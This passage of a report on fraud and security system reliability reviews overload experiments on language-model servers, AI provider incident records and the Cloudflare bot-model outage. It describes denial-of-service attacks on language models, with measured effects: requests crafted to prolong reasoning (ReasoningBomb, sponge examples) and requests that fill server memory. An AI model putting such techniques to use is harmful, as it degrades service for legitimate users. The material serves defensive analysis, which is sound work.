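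### Crowds, faults and persistent attackers

These programmes measure how well a system checks one person at a time. NIST ran its liveness test offline on stored images and spread the work over dozens of computers. DHS timed individual checks, and in 2024 the active checks took from 22 to nearly 40 seconds on average. Neither test measured how long people would wait if thousands tried to log in at once.

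False rejections could make such a surge worse, because rejected users try again. Suppose a system rejects 40% of honest users and each person makes up to four attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of failing, users would make about 1.6 attempts on average. But NIST warns that a second attempt may not help someone in a mask, because the algorithm may consistently fail on masked faces. If the same 40% failed every time, the average would be 2.2. A service with capacity for twice its normal number of users, at one attempt each, would then be overloaded on an ordinary day.

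Tests on stored images also leave out network faults, so they can't show what happens when the phone loses its connection or the matching service is unreachable. An outage like Cloudflare's, which also caused login failures, would not change any accuracy score.

The attackers in these tests don't learn from failure either. NIST used attack methods that were already public and kept each algorithm fixed, whereas a criminal targeting one bank can change the lighting, mask or video after each refusal. The best passive system in 2025 missed 1.7% of attacks. At that rate, even an attacker who learned nothing would have about an even chance of success within 40 attempts, unless the bank locked the account first. A criminal who finds out which product the bank uses may also be able to practise on another service that uses it, where refusals have no consequences and the bank never sees them.

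## Overload experiments on AI servers

The experiments most similar to a surge of logins were done on servers that run large language models, which are programs that read and write text. Researchers deliberately overloaded these servers, and some did not recover after the extra traffic stopped. Some security tools use such models, for example to analyse suspicious files.

### What the server does with a request

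A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a prefill stage, in which the model processes the whole prompt, and a decode stage, in which it generates the answer one token at a time. Longer prompts and answers both take more computing time, so the time needed can differ greatly between requests.

The model saves intermediate results for every token it has read or written, because it needs them to produce the next token. It stores them in the graphics processor's (GPU's) memory, in the KV cache. The server works on many requests together while others wait in a queue. With prefix caching, it keeps the saved results after answering a request, so that a later request beginning with the same text can skip that part. On the hardware that Huang and Liu (2026) used in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, reading a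 conversation of 21,600 tokens took about 2 seconds from scratch, but 0.15 seconds if the earlier part was still in the cache.

### Twelve minutes without an answer

Zhang and Wang ran the earlier example, a 107-second surge at 2.7 times capacity, on a real server. They used vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, on one GPU. Prompts averaged 12,000 tokens and answers about 400, and the server could complete 2.8 requests a second with the main model. After the surge, requests arrived at the normal rate of 0.6 times capacity for another 12 minutes, from clients that made up to four attempts of 120 seconds each.

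The obvious remedy is cancellation, where the server stops working on an attempt once the client has left. The table shows the outcomes of requests made in the 12 minutes after the surge. A request counted as answered if the full response arrived within 14 minutes.

| Retries | Cancellation | Requests answered | Service recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 72–75% | After 8 to 9 minutes |
| Off | On | 89–91% | After 6 minutes |
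| On | Off | 0% | Not within 12 minutes |
| On | On | 13–15% | Not within 12 minutes |

Two other models showed the same pattern, with 28% to 38% of requests answered when both retries and cancellation were on.

With retries on and cancellation off, the server finished attempts at 95% to 98% of its capacity, but none of the requests made after the surge got an answer in time. An operator who watched only the amount of completed work would have missed this failure.

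With cancellation on, the server still wasted work, but on attempts it started and then abandoned. It took attempts in order of arrival, and each retry went to the back of the queue. The queue held about 120 seconds' worth of attempts, so a retry typically reached the front less than half a second before its client disconnected. Even a lightly loaded server needed about 4.5 seconds to give a full answer, so the client disconnected after the server had started reading its long prompt, and then sent another retry. In the traces of the main model, 79% to 85% of the prompt tokens the server processed belonged to attempts it later abandoned. At the default settings, about half of that wasted reading was already under way on the GPU when the cancellation arrived, and the server couldn't stop it.

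vLLM's monitoring made the problem harder to see because its counter of prompt tokens includes a prompt only once the model has written the first token of its answer. During the 12 minutes after the surge, the counter missed between a fifth and two-thirds of the prompt tokens the server had accepted. Software that adds servers when this counter rises would have underestimated the load.

Smaller surges did less harm. At 1.5 times capacity, the surge left a backlog of 54 seconds, and all three models recovered despite retries. At twice capacity, the backlog was 107 seconds and two of the three recovered. At 2.7 times, it was 182 seconds and none did. Zhang and Wang ran each combination only once in this comparison, but the results suggest that a server risks staying overloaded once its backlog takes about as long to clear as clients will wait. A payment check with a deadline of 100 ms would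 reach that point after about 60 ms of a surge at 2.7 times capacity. Whether it then stayed overloaded would depend on how often its clients retried.

Retries can also cause harm when they arrive all at once. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a small stress test in which 100 AI agents met the same brief fault at a simulated provider and retried after the same fixed interval. Each wave of retries exceeded the provider's rate limit, and 25% of requests failed permanently. Longer, randomised pauses between attempts solved the problem in that test. Zhang and Wang's clients already waited a random 0.25 to 3 seconds, but this helped little with a backlog of three minutes.

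Pandey and Singh also found an example of silent degradation that appears only under load, caused by a fault in their own test software. When the software switched to a backup model, it preserved nearly all conversations if five were running at once, but only about 28% if 100 were. Fragments of other conversations had got into the prompts, but measuring delays would not reveal this, and every response carried the code for success.

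### Refusing retries or joining them

Zhang and Wang then compared ways to keep retries from creating new work. A retry budget limits retries to a fixed share of traffic. In their test, a proxy (software between clients and the server) refused retries once they exceeded 10% of first attempts over the past minute. Request coalescing connects a retry to the attempt already waiting or running, so the server does the work only once.

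In the table, later requests are those that arrived at least two minutes after the surge ended.

| Control | Service recovered | Later requests answered within 2 minutes | Surge requests answered within 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0% | 51–53% |
| Retry budget | Yes | 78–82% | 51–54% |
| Retry budget and cancellation | Yes | 99% | 51–53% |
| Coalescing | Yes | 83–90% | 100% |
| Coalescing, with cancellation delayed by 10 seconds | Yes | 89% | 100% |

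The retry budget restored service for clients that arrived after the surge but did not help those that arrived during it. With coalescing, every client eventually got an answer, though nearly half of the surge requests took longer than two minutes.

Coalescing and immediate cancellation didn't work together. The proxy cancelled each attempt before its retry could join it, so it connected no retries and service did not return. Waiting 10 seconds before cancelling solved this because clients retried within 3 seconds, and the proxy never had to cancel anything in those runs.

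Limiting the queue length worked only under some conditions. With at most 100 attempts in vLLM, service recovered quickly, but only 41% of surge requests got an answer, a smaller share than with no control. A limit of 338, about as many as the server could process in 120 seconds, restored service in only two of four runs.

Recovery also depended on the order in which the proxy passed on waiting attempts. With the limit of 100 in place, service did not recover when the proxy passed on the oldest attempts first, even if it refused attempts it expected to miss their deadline. Service recovered when the proxy switched to the newest first whenever more than 50 attempts were waiting. The server then spent its time on clients who were likely to still be waiting for an answer, and 93% to 94% of surge requests eventually succeeded.

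The best control for a security service depends on how useful a late answer is. A shop can't use a fraud score that arrives two minutes after the customer has left, so a retry budget with cancellation would suit a payment check better. An email filter can hold a message until its analysis is ready, so coalescing would suit it better. But coalescing requires every attempt to carry the same identifier and reach the same proxy, and OpenAI's standard Python software didn't send such an identifier unless the developer added one.

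These results come from one type of GPU, artificial prompts and a single retry policy, mostly with two to four runs per setting.

### How a cache collapse outlasts its cause

Huang and Liu studied AI agents, language models that work through a task in steps, and found a similar trap that needs no retries. An agent calls a tool such as a search, receives the result and continues. At each step it sends the whole conversation to the server again, so prefix caching saves a lot of work.

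In the main experiment, each agent session had 25 steps, and its conversation grew from 6,000 to 37,000 tokens. A new session arrived every 29 seconds on average, about 70% of the rate the server could sustain. Huang and Liu ran pairs of 90-minute tests, with the same sessions arriving at the same times. In one test of each pair, they added about 16 sessions over five minutes.

In 9 of 12 pairs, only the server that received the burst stayed degraded to the end. The share of its prompt tokens found in the cache fell from about 95% to 10–12%, and its throughput roughly halved. At the end, it had 109 to 159 unfinished sessions, compared with 5 to 9 on the server without a burst. In two other pairs both servers degraded, and in one neither did. A server could therefore collapse at this load by chance without a burst, but a burst made collapse much more likely.

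Slow answers sustain the collapse because they keep sessions open for longer. On average,

active sessions = sessions arriving per second × steps per session × (pause between steps + response time).

With a pause of 5 seconds and a response time of 3 seconds, about seven sessions are active. If the response time rises to 16 seconds, about 18 are active, which is as many average conversations as the server's memory can hold. Beyond that point, the server deletes one session's saved results to make room for another. When the session that lost its results returns, the server must reread its conversation from the start, which slows every session further and keeps even more of them active.

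To check that this was more than an ordinary backlog, Huang and Liu switched off prefix caching, which lowered the server's capacity, and sent an equally large burst while it was running at about 80% of that capacity. With no cache to lose, the server only had extra work to finish, and the backlog rose and then fell in all four runs, although two servers were still catching up at the end.

They also estimated when a collapsed server can clear its backlog. If it must reread the conversation at every step, one session takes about 78 seconds of computing time, so new sessions must arrive further apart than that. In the main experiment, they arrived every 29 seconds. Tests with slower arrivals agreed with the estimate. The remaining work grew when sessions arrived every 71 seconds, stayed roughly level at every 100 seconds and shrank at every 167 seconds. Even at the slowest rate, the cache had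 not recovered by the end of the test.

A change in user behaviour could cause the same collapse without a surge in traffic. When long sessions replaced short ones but the arrival rate stayed the same, the server collapsed in both runs. A loose limit on the number of sessions didn't prevent this, and a tight limit made users wait needlessly while sessions were still short.

### Why suspending sessions worked

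In another set of runs, Huang and Liu let servers collapse and then introduced different controls six minutes after the burst had ended.

| Control | Servers that recovered | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 8 | |
| Hold back new sessions | 2 of 8 | 21–23 minutes |
| Adjust the session limit to response times and suspend the excess | 5 of 7 | 14–25 minutes |
| Fix the session limit and suspend the excess | 7 of 7 | At most 6 minutes |
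| Limit total conversation length and suspend the excess | 7 of 7 | Under 5 minutes |

Holding back new sessions does nothing about the ones already competing for memory. When the controls began, the system had 29 to 48 sessions, far more than the 18 that fit in memory, and together they had 421 to 831 steps left. At the collapsed server's speed of about 0.4 steps a second, finishing those steps would take 18 to 35 minutes.

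A suspended session sends no requests for a while, so the server can delete its saved results without having to recompute them immediately. The remaining sessions fit in memory, so the server can reuse their cached conversations and they finish quickly. Suspended sessions then return one at a time, and the server usually has to reread each conversation in full once.

Users still had to wait. With the limit on total conversation length, sessions that arrived in the 20 minutes after it began took a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 3.8 minutes on servers that had never collapsed. When the server only held back new sessions, 317 of 349 were unfinished at the end of the test.

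Suspension can't make up for a lack of capacity. In tests on a larger model, which replayed the lengths and timing of real coding sessions, the limit on total conversation length restored the cache in all three runs at the lower of two arrival rates. But the queue kept growing slowly, because sessions arrived slightly faster than a healthy server could finish them. The evidence that a burst caused the collapse was weaker there, since one server degraded after about 55 minutes without a burst. On the smaller model, adding ordinary computer memory as a second cache only delayed the collapse, and four of six servers still collapsed after a burst.

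### The same trap on another system

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, independently found the same kind of collapse. They used SGLang, another program for serving language models, with one GPU to read prompts and another to write answers. The server replayed recorded coding sessions, and before the surge it read prompts at only a twelfth of its maximum speed.

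In one experiment, the number of new sessions doubled for ten minutes. Over the next hour, the number that finished without a long delay fell by 88%, from 138 an hour to 17. The median wait for the first token rose from 0.2 seconds to about 60 seconds. Yet the server still completed 80% as many individual requests as it did without the surge, so counting requests alone would have made the slowdown look mild. After a smaller surge of 33%, the server recovered within 20 minutes.

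Lu and colleagues then tested why the server stayed slow. They sent a burst of short sessions and ended all of them when the burst stopped. Service returned within two minutes. When they let the same sessions finish on their own, the server stayed slow even after the last one ended, because ordinary sessions had piled up in the meantime.

In simulations of a larger system, a collapsed server recovered when new sessions arrived at 10% of the rate that would overload a healthy server, but not at 20%. Before the surge, it had handled 50%. This agrees with Huang and Liu's finding that traffic must fall far below its normal level before the backlog can clear.

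Their own remedy, Basin, limits the entry of new sessions and lets admitted ones continue, but it gives priority to requests from sessions that arrived early and are likely to stay short. In simulations of a server that had already collapsed, removing this priority rule cut the number of sessions finished in good time to about a third, while removing the limit on entry made almost no difference. Low-priority sessions have to wait, much as suspended ones do. This study and Huang and Liu's therefore both suggest that recovery depends on reducing competition among sessions that have already started, although the two seem at first to conflict.

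### Requests that make a model work longer

Attackers can overload a server without sending more requests than usual if each request takes longer to answer. According to *Inducing Overthink* (2026), researchers showed in 2021 that specially chosen inputs, called sponge examples, could raise the energy use and response time of real translation services by up to 6,000 times. Attackers have more opportunity to do this with models that reason in writing before they answer. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such models may write long, repetitive reasoning even for 2 + 3.

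In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated an attack on a server that handled one request at a time, replacing 10% of simple factual questions with requests built to prolong the model's reasoning. The damage depended on the operator's limit on answer length.

| Maximum tokens per answer | Computing time taken by hostile requests | Honest requests completed per minute, before and during the attack |
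|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 27% | 9.7 and 6.9 |
| 8,000 | 43% | 8.7 and 5.7 |
| 16,000 | 57% | 7.9 and 4.4 |
| 32,000 | 64% | 8.5 and 4.3 |

With the highest limit on answer length, the server could complete only about 4.8 requests a minute during the attack, counting both legitimate and hostile ones. At 60% of its normal capacity, it would have received about 5.1 requests a minute, so replacing a tenth of them with hostile ones would have overloaded it without increasing the total number of requests. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the server could still have kept up, but legitimate users who needed longer answers would have had them cut off.

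Servers that handle many requests together may resist such attacks better. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) found attacks aimed only at producing long answers largely ineffective against modern serving software, because one long answer did little to delay other users. Attacks that filled the server's shared memory still caused very long waits.

Results from Li and colleagues also suggest that memory is a weak point. They sent ten hostile requests a minute, a rate that commercial services commonly allow, to a private server with four consumer-grade GPUs. Unfinished answers filled the server's memory, and after about 80 hostile requests, many other requests failed or timed out. A server this small is easier to overload than a large commercial one, and the researchers did not try to disrupt any public service.

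Two defences were tested on a more powerful server. Software that looked for repetitive answers delayed the collapse by only a few dozen hostile requests. Doing a fixed amount of work on each request before sending it back to the queue kept the service running against a single attacker. But this slowed legitimate requests for long answers, and several attackers at once could still fill the queue.

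### What carries over to fraud scoring

None of these experiments tested a fraud or security product. The tree-based models that banks commonly use take little compute and check a limited number of yes-or-no conditions for each payment, so a thief can't choose an amount or a shop that makes the model run for minutes. When such a system is overloaded, the bottleneck is more likely to be the lookup of cardholder data or the human reviewers.

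A cache of cardholder histories can also fail, but the feedback that Huang and Liu found would probably be weaker there. An agent session returns to the server many times and needs its conversation each time, while a payment normally needs the cardholder's history only once. Slow answers would therefore add less to the data the cache must hold.

Retries carry over more directly, because they depend on how long clients wait and how often they try again. They can also create more work for human reviewers. Suppose the invented bank held every flagged payment for review, and the 4,995 honest customers flagged on a calm day each tried once more. If the model also flagged the second attempts, alerts would rise from 5,895 to 10,890, above the 6,500 that reviewers can handle. Attaching each new attempt to the open case, as coalescing does, would keep the number of cases at 5,895.

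The findings apply most directly to security and fraud tools built on language models. An email filter built on a language model must process whatever strangers send, so an attacker could email it text designed to prolong analysis without an account on the model's server. If the filter delivers messages unchecked when analysis takes too long, other hostile messages could get through in the meantime.

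Tools that use agents to investigate alerts would be closest to Huang and Liu's experiment. A wave of alerts would start many investigations at once, each sending repeated requests to the server. Intruders could set off false alarms to cause such a wave. Suspending some investigations might restore the server's speed, but the security team would have to decide which alerts could safely wait.

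## Incident records from AI service providers

Incident records from companies that run AI servers for customers add to the overload experiments by showing which failures occur in practice and how staff notice and repair them. Nearly all of these records concern language models and other generative AI, so they are only indirect evidence about fraud and security systems.

### Serious incidents at Microsoft

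In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) studied incidents on the platform where their employer, Microsoft, runs AI models. They included every incident from April to June 2025 that the company had graded 2 or 2.5 on a scale from 0 (the worst) to 4, a total of 156, or about 12 a week. Incidents graded 2.5 were as harmful as those graded 2, but engineers resolved them during business hours.

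Two engineers first labelled about a fifth of the incidents by cause and used their disagreements to refine the rules. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each. When the team labelled 31 incidents a second time, about 90% of the labels matched. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.89 out of 1. The team counted each incident only under the first cause in its summary, so the figures don't measure how often causes combine.

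| Where the cause lay | Incidents | Most common forms within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine (the program that runs the model) | 94 (60%) | Timeouts (40%), exhausted resources (29%), crashes (12%) |
| Infrastructure | 31 (20%) | Wrong deployment settings (26%), faulty machines (19%) |
| Model configuration | 25 (16%) | Wrong or missing request headers (81%), invalid output (19%) |
| Operations | 6 (4%) | Problems while releasing changes (33%) |

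Engine timeouts and exhausted resources account for about 65 incidents, or 42% of the total. Overload produced the same symptoms in the laboratory, but they can have other causes. In one of the paper's cases, the front end timed out on long requests that the server behind it later completed.

Monitoring detected 115 incidents (74%) before any customer reported them. Engineers needed a hotfix, an urgent change to code or settings, in 44 incidents (28%). In 75 (48%), they only watched, typically because the problem was temporary or the system recovered by itself. But in May, a quarter of the incidents took about 49 hours or more to bring under control.

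All 156 incidents had an HTTP error code, the number a web server returns when a request fails. The data is therefore unlikely to include cases where a model answered promptly but wrongly, unless the wrong answer also caused another failure. Only about five incidents, or 3%, involved invalid output. The paper describes a speech model that sometimes produced malformed output under load, which caused errors in the software that read it.

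### How AI incidents differ from other cloud incidents

In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used earlier Microsoft records, from June 2020 to February 2024. They collected hundreds of thousands of resolved incidents that belonged to a generative-AI service or had a word such as "GPT" in the title, and the same number from Microsoft's other cloud services.

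| | Generative AI | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that a person reported, not a monitor | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors reported | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents they reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Incidents that engineers ended with an improvised fix | 22.4% | 54.7% |

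Engineers had adapted many of the AI monitors from other services. Such monitors track measures such as processor use and response time, which reveal little about whether an answer makes sense. Users were often the ones who reported bad answers. The study records who detected an incident but not how long detection took.

Based on the averages in the table, AI incidents took about 72% longer to mitigate, although the paper elsewhere gives the ratio as 1.83. The gap remained when Chen and colleagues compared incidents of the same severity, or incidents that engineers resolved in the same way.

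These differences may be partly because the AI services were newer. At the time, 46% of them were still in development or preview, and a fair test would compare them with equally new services of other kinds. The study compares what happens after a failure. It can't show that AI services fail more often, because the researchers chose equal numbers of incidents from both groups.

To examine symptoms, Chen and colleagues selected severe incidents with a detailed account of the cause. Of these, 14.5% involved invalid output, compared with 3% in the later study. The two figures aren't directly comparable and can't be read as a decline by 2025, because Chen and colleagues sorted incidents by symptom and Ranganathan and colleagues sorted them by cause. The 14.5% includes 3.8% in which a content filter malfunctioned, either letting harmful text through or blocking harmless requests. These filters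 are the closest thing in either study to a fraud or security check, which can fail in the same two ways.

### What providers publish

Microsoft doesn't disclose how many requests it handled or how many servers it ran, so neither study yields a failure rate per request or server. Public status pages at least show how often incidents are reported. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected every report up to August 2024 for eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI. The median incident took between 46 and 79 minutes to resolve, depending on the service. For the main chatbots and programming interfaces (APIs) of OpenAI and Anthropic, the median gap between incidents was about two days.

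Incidents at these two companies were more common on weekdays, and incidents at all three peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. Heavy traffic may be one reason, but engineers also tend to release changes during working hours, when more users are there to notice a fault.

The study measures a day's availability as

availability = 1 − (minutes of major outage + 0.3 × minutes of partial outage) / 1,440.

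OpenAI's API averaged 99.82% availability, equivalent to about 16 hours of full outage a year. This figure follows industry practice in counting an hour of partial outage as 0.3 hours of full outage, so it understates downtime for a customer whose requests all fail during a partial outage.

*AIDA* (Wenbin Wu, 2026) presents a newer registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers from January 2025 to October 2026. OpenAI disruptions that affected developers and lasted 1 to 24 hours total 887 hours, or about 5.5% of the period. That is roughly 30 times the downtime implied by 99.82% availability. The service may have become less reliable, but the registry also covers newer products and counts partial disruptions at their full length.

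The number of incidents also depends on how a company files its reports. The Chinese developer Moonshot opened 35 hourly tickets during a single outage in July 2026, which Wenbin Wu merged into one. After such merging, the registry holds 727 incidents for Anthropic and four for Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba probably published less, since Qwen is unlikely to have been 180 times as reliable.

Public reports rarely explain what went wrong. Only 6% of those that Chu and colleagues (2025) collected led to a published postmortem, and Wenbin Wu found that 95% of status reports gave no cause. Capacity overload accounted for 19% of the disruptions for which AI providers did state a cause. If 5% of the 709 disruptions in that part of the registry had a stated cause, that 19% is about seven incidents. Records of ordinary cloud services are little better. For *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information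 Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026) collected 3,087 public reports from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but could extract root causes only from Microsoft's 127.

A provider's outage also doesn't necessarily stop the businesses that depend on it. Wenbin Wu compared the registry with automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain, where developers appear to use AI to write trading programs. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing new programs fell by about a third, while programs already in use kept trading as usual. A fraud model on a bank's own computers would keep scoring payments while an outside AI provider was down, but a security tool that sends every suspicious email to that provider would stop working.

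### A month of worse answers

In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers while the service kept running. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic traces the problem to three overlapping faults and says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

| Fault | Effect | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Worse answers from the Sonnet 4 model | Began 5 August, fix released from 4 September |
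| A wrong setting on some servers | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in program code | 25 August to 2 September |
| New code exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips | The model sometimes couldn't choose the most likely next token | Began in late August, last change reversed on 12 September |

The first fault initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally increased that share. It peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, a programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Some users were affected much more than others, because a user's later requests tended to go to the same server as the first.

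Anthropic checked its models by running benchmarks, having engineers try them out and releasing changes to a small group first. Yet its evaluations didn't pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Chance variation in test scores can hide such a fault. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and all of those answers are wrong, the expected score falls to 79.4%. That drop is smaller than the 1.3 points or so by which chance typically moves a score on a test of that size. If 16% of requests went to the wrong server, the score would fall to about 67%, which would be easy to notice, but only if the test requests took the same route as customers' requests. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on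 the systems that customers use.

User complaints were hard to interpret as well. Early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and later ones conflicted because each fault had different symptoms on different hardware. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase to the load-balancing change.

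An ordinary outage gets attention much faster than a fault in output quality. When ChatGPT failed on 10 April 2024, user reports began to climb at about 17:30, according to Chu and colleagues (2025), and OpenAI was investigating by 17:56. The first fault in Anthropic's incident began on 5 August 2025, and the company opened its investigation in late August. On 9 September, five weeks after the fault began, Willison (2025) quoted a public notice that gave the fault's dates. Anthropic's status entry, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the incident as resolved on 17 September.

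A fraud team would find a similar fault harder to notice, because a wrong score has no visible sign like stray Thai characters. Suppose the fault gave very low scores to 0.8% of the invented bank's payments. On a calm day, the bank would catch about seven fewer frauds than its usual 900, which is well within normal variation. If the fault affected 16% of payments, the bank would catch 144 fewer. Alerts would also fall by 16%, which an attentive operator might spot that day, but confirmation from defrauded customers could take weeks.

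### Failures that leave no record

Pandey and Singh argue that crashes, errors and timeouts get fixed because monitoring alerts engineers within minutes, while silent failures persist because nothing draws attention to them. Incident records are therefore biased toward failures that monitoring detects. Pandey and Singh's catalogue has only five entries, too few to estimate how many failures are silent.

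*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wei Wu, 2026) records only silent failures, 22 of them over eight weeks, all from one personal-assistant system that Wu runs. They stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the system's output caught about 70% of them, while most of the system's 4,286 automated tests and its other checks kept passing. In one case, the software stored an error page instead of news, and the language model turned it into a confident report about an invented crisis at the AI platform Hugging Face. Data from one system can't show how common such failures are elsewhere, and the collection leaves out any that nobody has noticed yet.

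Standard metrics miss many kinds of failure, though better ones might detect more. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study of seven kinds of failure in AI agents in which no standard metric detected more than two.

Statistics can also omit a silent failure that a company has reported. Wenbin Wu's registry counts disruption hours only for incidents of up to 24 hours, which is a sensible limit for studying outages but would exclude a quality fault that lasted a month.

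No comparable public record appears to exist for fraud detection or identity checks. The registry's 30 providers include no bank, fraud-scoring company or identity-check vendor, and Cloudflare is listed only as a supplier of network infrastructure. European fraud statistics count fraudulent payments, but not how many a model should have stopped. NIST and DHS measure error rates in tests, not failures in use. The public learns about such systems mostly from individual cases that a company or journalist chose to describe.

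Banks also have a reason for secrecy that applies less to chatbot providers. If a bank announced that its fraud model had been missing a certain kind of payment since Monday, criminals would know exactly what to try, while honest customers would benefit very little.

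## Case reports of deployed systems that failed

Some of the public cases are much easier for outsiders to check than others. Cloudflare published a timeline of its 18 November 2025 outage the same day, but the most important claims about PayPal's failure three months earlier come from a newspaper that didn't name its sources.

### Cloudflare: a file that was too long

Cloudflare runs its customers' web traffic through a proxy, software that checks each request before passing it to the customer's site. A bot-detection model does one of these checks, using the features listed in a feature file. A database query produces a new version of this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare copies it to every machine in its network.

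At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions in that database. The query asked for the columns of a table with a certain name but didn't specify which database to look in. Until then, the query had returned each feature once. After the change, it also returned columns from the underlying tables that held the data, so many features appeared more than once. The model used about 60 features, and the proxy accepted at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit. (Cloudflare also says the file doubled in size, which would mean only about 120 features, and doesn't explain the difference.)

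The limit keeps the bot module from taking too much memory, which the proxy reserves for the features in advance to run faster. But the programmers had assumed that the file would always be valid. Cloudflare was also moving customers from an old proxy to a new one, and the two handled the invalid file differently.

| Part of the network | What went wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| New proxy | It crashed when it read the file | Visitors saw error pages instead of customers' sites |
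| Old proxy | It gave every request a bot score of zero | Sites that blocked bots also blocked people; sites that ignored the score noticed nothing |
| Access, a login service for companies' internal applications | Most new logins failed | Nobody got in unchecked, and people already logged in could carry on |
| Turnstile, a check that a visitor is human | It didn't load | Most customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel |
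| Email filter | It lost one source of information on senders' reputations | It caught less spam, but mail kept flowing |

A low bot score means that a request is probably automated, so a site on the old proxy that blocked low scores blocked every request. Its recall and false positive rate were both 100%. The old proxy returned no server errors, so a monitor that counted only errors would have shown a healthy service, even though the old proxy, like the new one, could no longer use the model.

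### Two hours to find the cause

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors reached customers' sites, and staff began investigating a minute later. But they weren't confident that the feature file was the trigger until 13:37. Installing an earlier version of the file across the network took another 53 minutes.

The delay happened partly because the errors came and went, which staff thought looked more like an attack than an internal fault. Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, so the query produced a bad file when it ran on an updated part and a good file otherwise. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by Cisco's network-monitoring service ThousandEyes, describes how the same test of the same site could succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45.

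Cloudflare's team suspected a denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a service with requests to overwhelm it. The company had recently faced a series of very large ones. Its status page also went down, even though it ran entirely on other companies' equipment. This was a coincidence, but it made some of the team think an attacker was targeting both the status page and Cloudflare's own systems.

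Staff also began by treating a symptom, because the first problem they noticed was in Workers KV, a data store that depends on the proxy. They tried to restore it by limiting traffic. At 13:05, before anyone had confirmed the cause, they switched Workers KV and Access to an older version of the proxy, which reduced the damage.

### A second disruption after the repair

Cloudflare's control panel was hard to reach from 11:30 to 13:10, and again from 14:40 to 15:30. The second disruption began ten minutes after engineers installed the good file, as customers who had been unable to log in all tried at once. Their repeated attempts added to the load. Service returned when engineers let the control panel's software handle more requests in parallel.

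The security company's login system had the combination of backlog and retries that, in theory, can cause a metastable failure. It's unclear whether one occurred, because engineers added capacity before anyone could learn whether the backlog would have cleared by itself.

The failure also slowed responses from the network that Cloudflare uses to deliver customers' content. Its debugging tools automatically attach extra information to unexpected errors, and there were so many errors that the tools used enough processor time to cause the delay.

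Some customers routed their traffic around Cloudflare before the repair. ThousandEyes saw the first of them do so at 11:48, when Cloudflare publicly acknowledged the problem. The social network X followed at about 13:40 and became reachable again, although the network delay from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 ms. These sites also lost Cloudflare's bot filter, so in effect they chose to fail open. Some stayed off Cloudflare for 24 hours or more after the repair. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for organisations that had improvised like this, including who approved the changes and whether anyone planned to undo them.

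### How much of this was AI?

Most of the causes were ordinary software errors. The query was too vague, the proxy did not check the file, and the new proxy crashed instead of continuing without bot scores. A file of hand-written blocking rules could have brought down the network in the same way.

An outage on 5 December 2025 supports this. Cloudflare changed a setting in a security tool while protecting customers from a vulnerability in React, a popular set of programming tools. *Code Orange* (Cloudflare, 2025) reports that 28% of the applications behind its network then received no traffic for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare (2026) traces the failure to code that tried to use a nonexistent object, and doesn't mention a machine-learning model. In both outages, a change reached the whole network within seconds because Cloudflare released configuration changes without the gradual, monitored process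 it used for new software.

The model contributed to the problem because its features needed constant updating, which meant 288 new files a day, each of which could spread an error everywhere. But attackers also made the December change urgent, and that change came from people updating a security tool. The pressure to act fast seems to come from defending against opponents who adapt, whether or not the defence uses AI.

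Whether an outage is labelled an AI incident can depend on how it is described. On the day of the outage, Cloudflare described the trigger as a change to database permissions. In its 2026 post, it described the trigger as "a failed rollout of our Bot Management detection machine learning classifier". Both descriptions are accurate, but a researcher collecting AI incidents by keyword search might find only the second.

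### What Cloudflare changed

Cloudflare announced on 1 May 2026 that it had finished a programme of repairs. Most configuration changes now go out in stages, and a tool called Snapstone reverses them if the network's health gets worse. If the proxy can't read a new feature file, it keeps using the old one, and if there is no old one, it lets traffic through.

During the outage, Cloudflare's own access controls kept some staff from the tools they needed, and customers couldn't change their settings because the login page relied on Turnstile. The company has since created backup ways for staff to log in to 18 key services, and it rehearsed using them with more than 200 people on 7 April 2026. AI tools now check new code against written rules, one of which bans the command that crashed the new proxy, except in tests and one type of build file.

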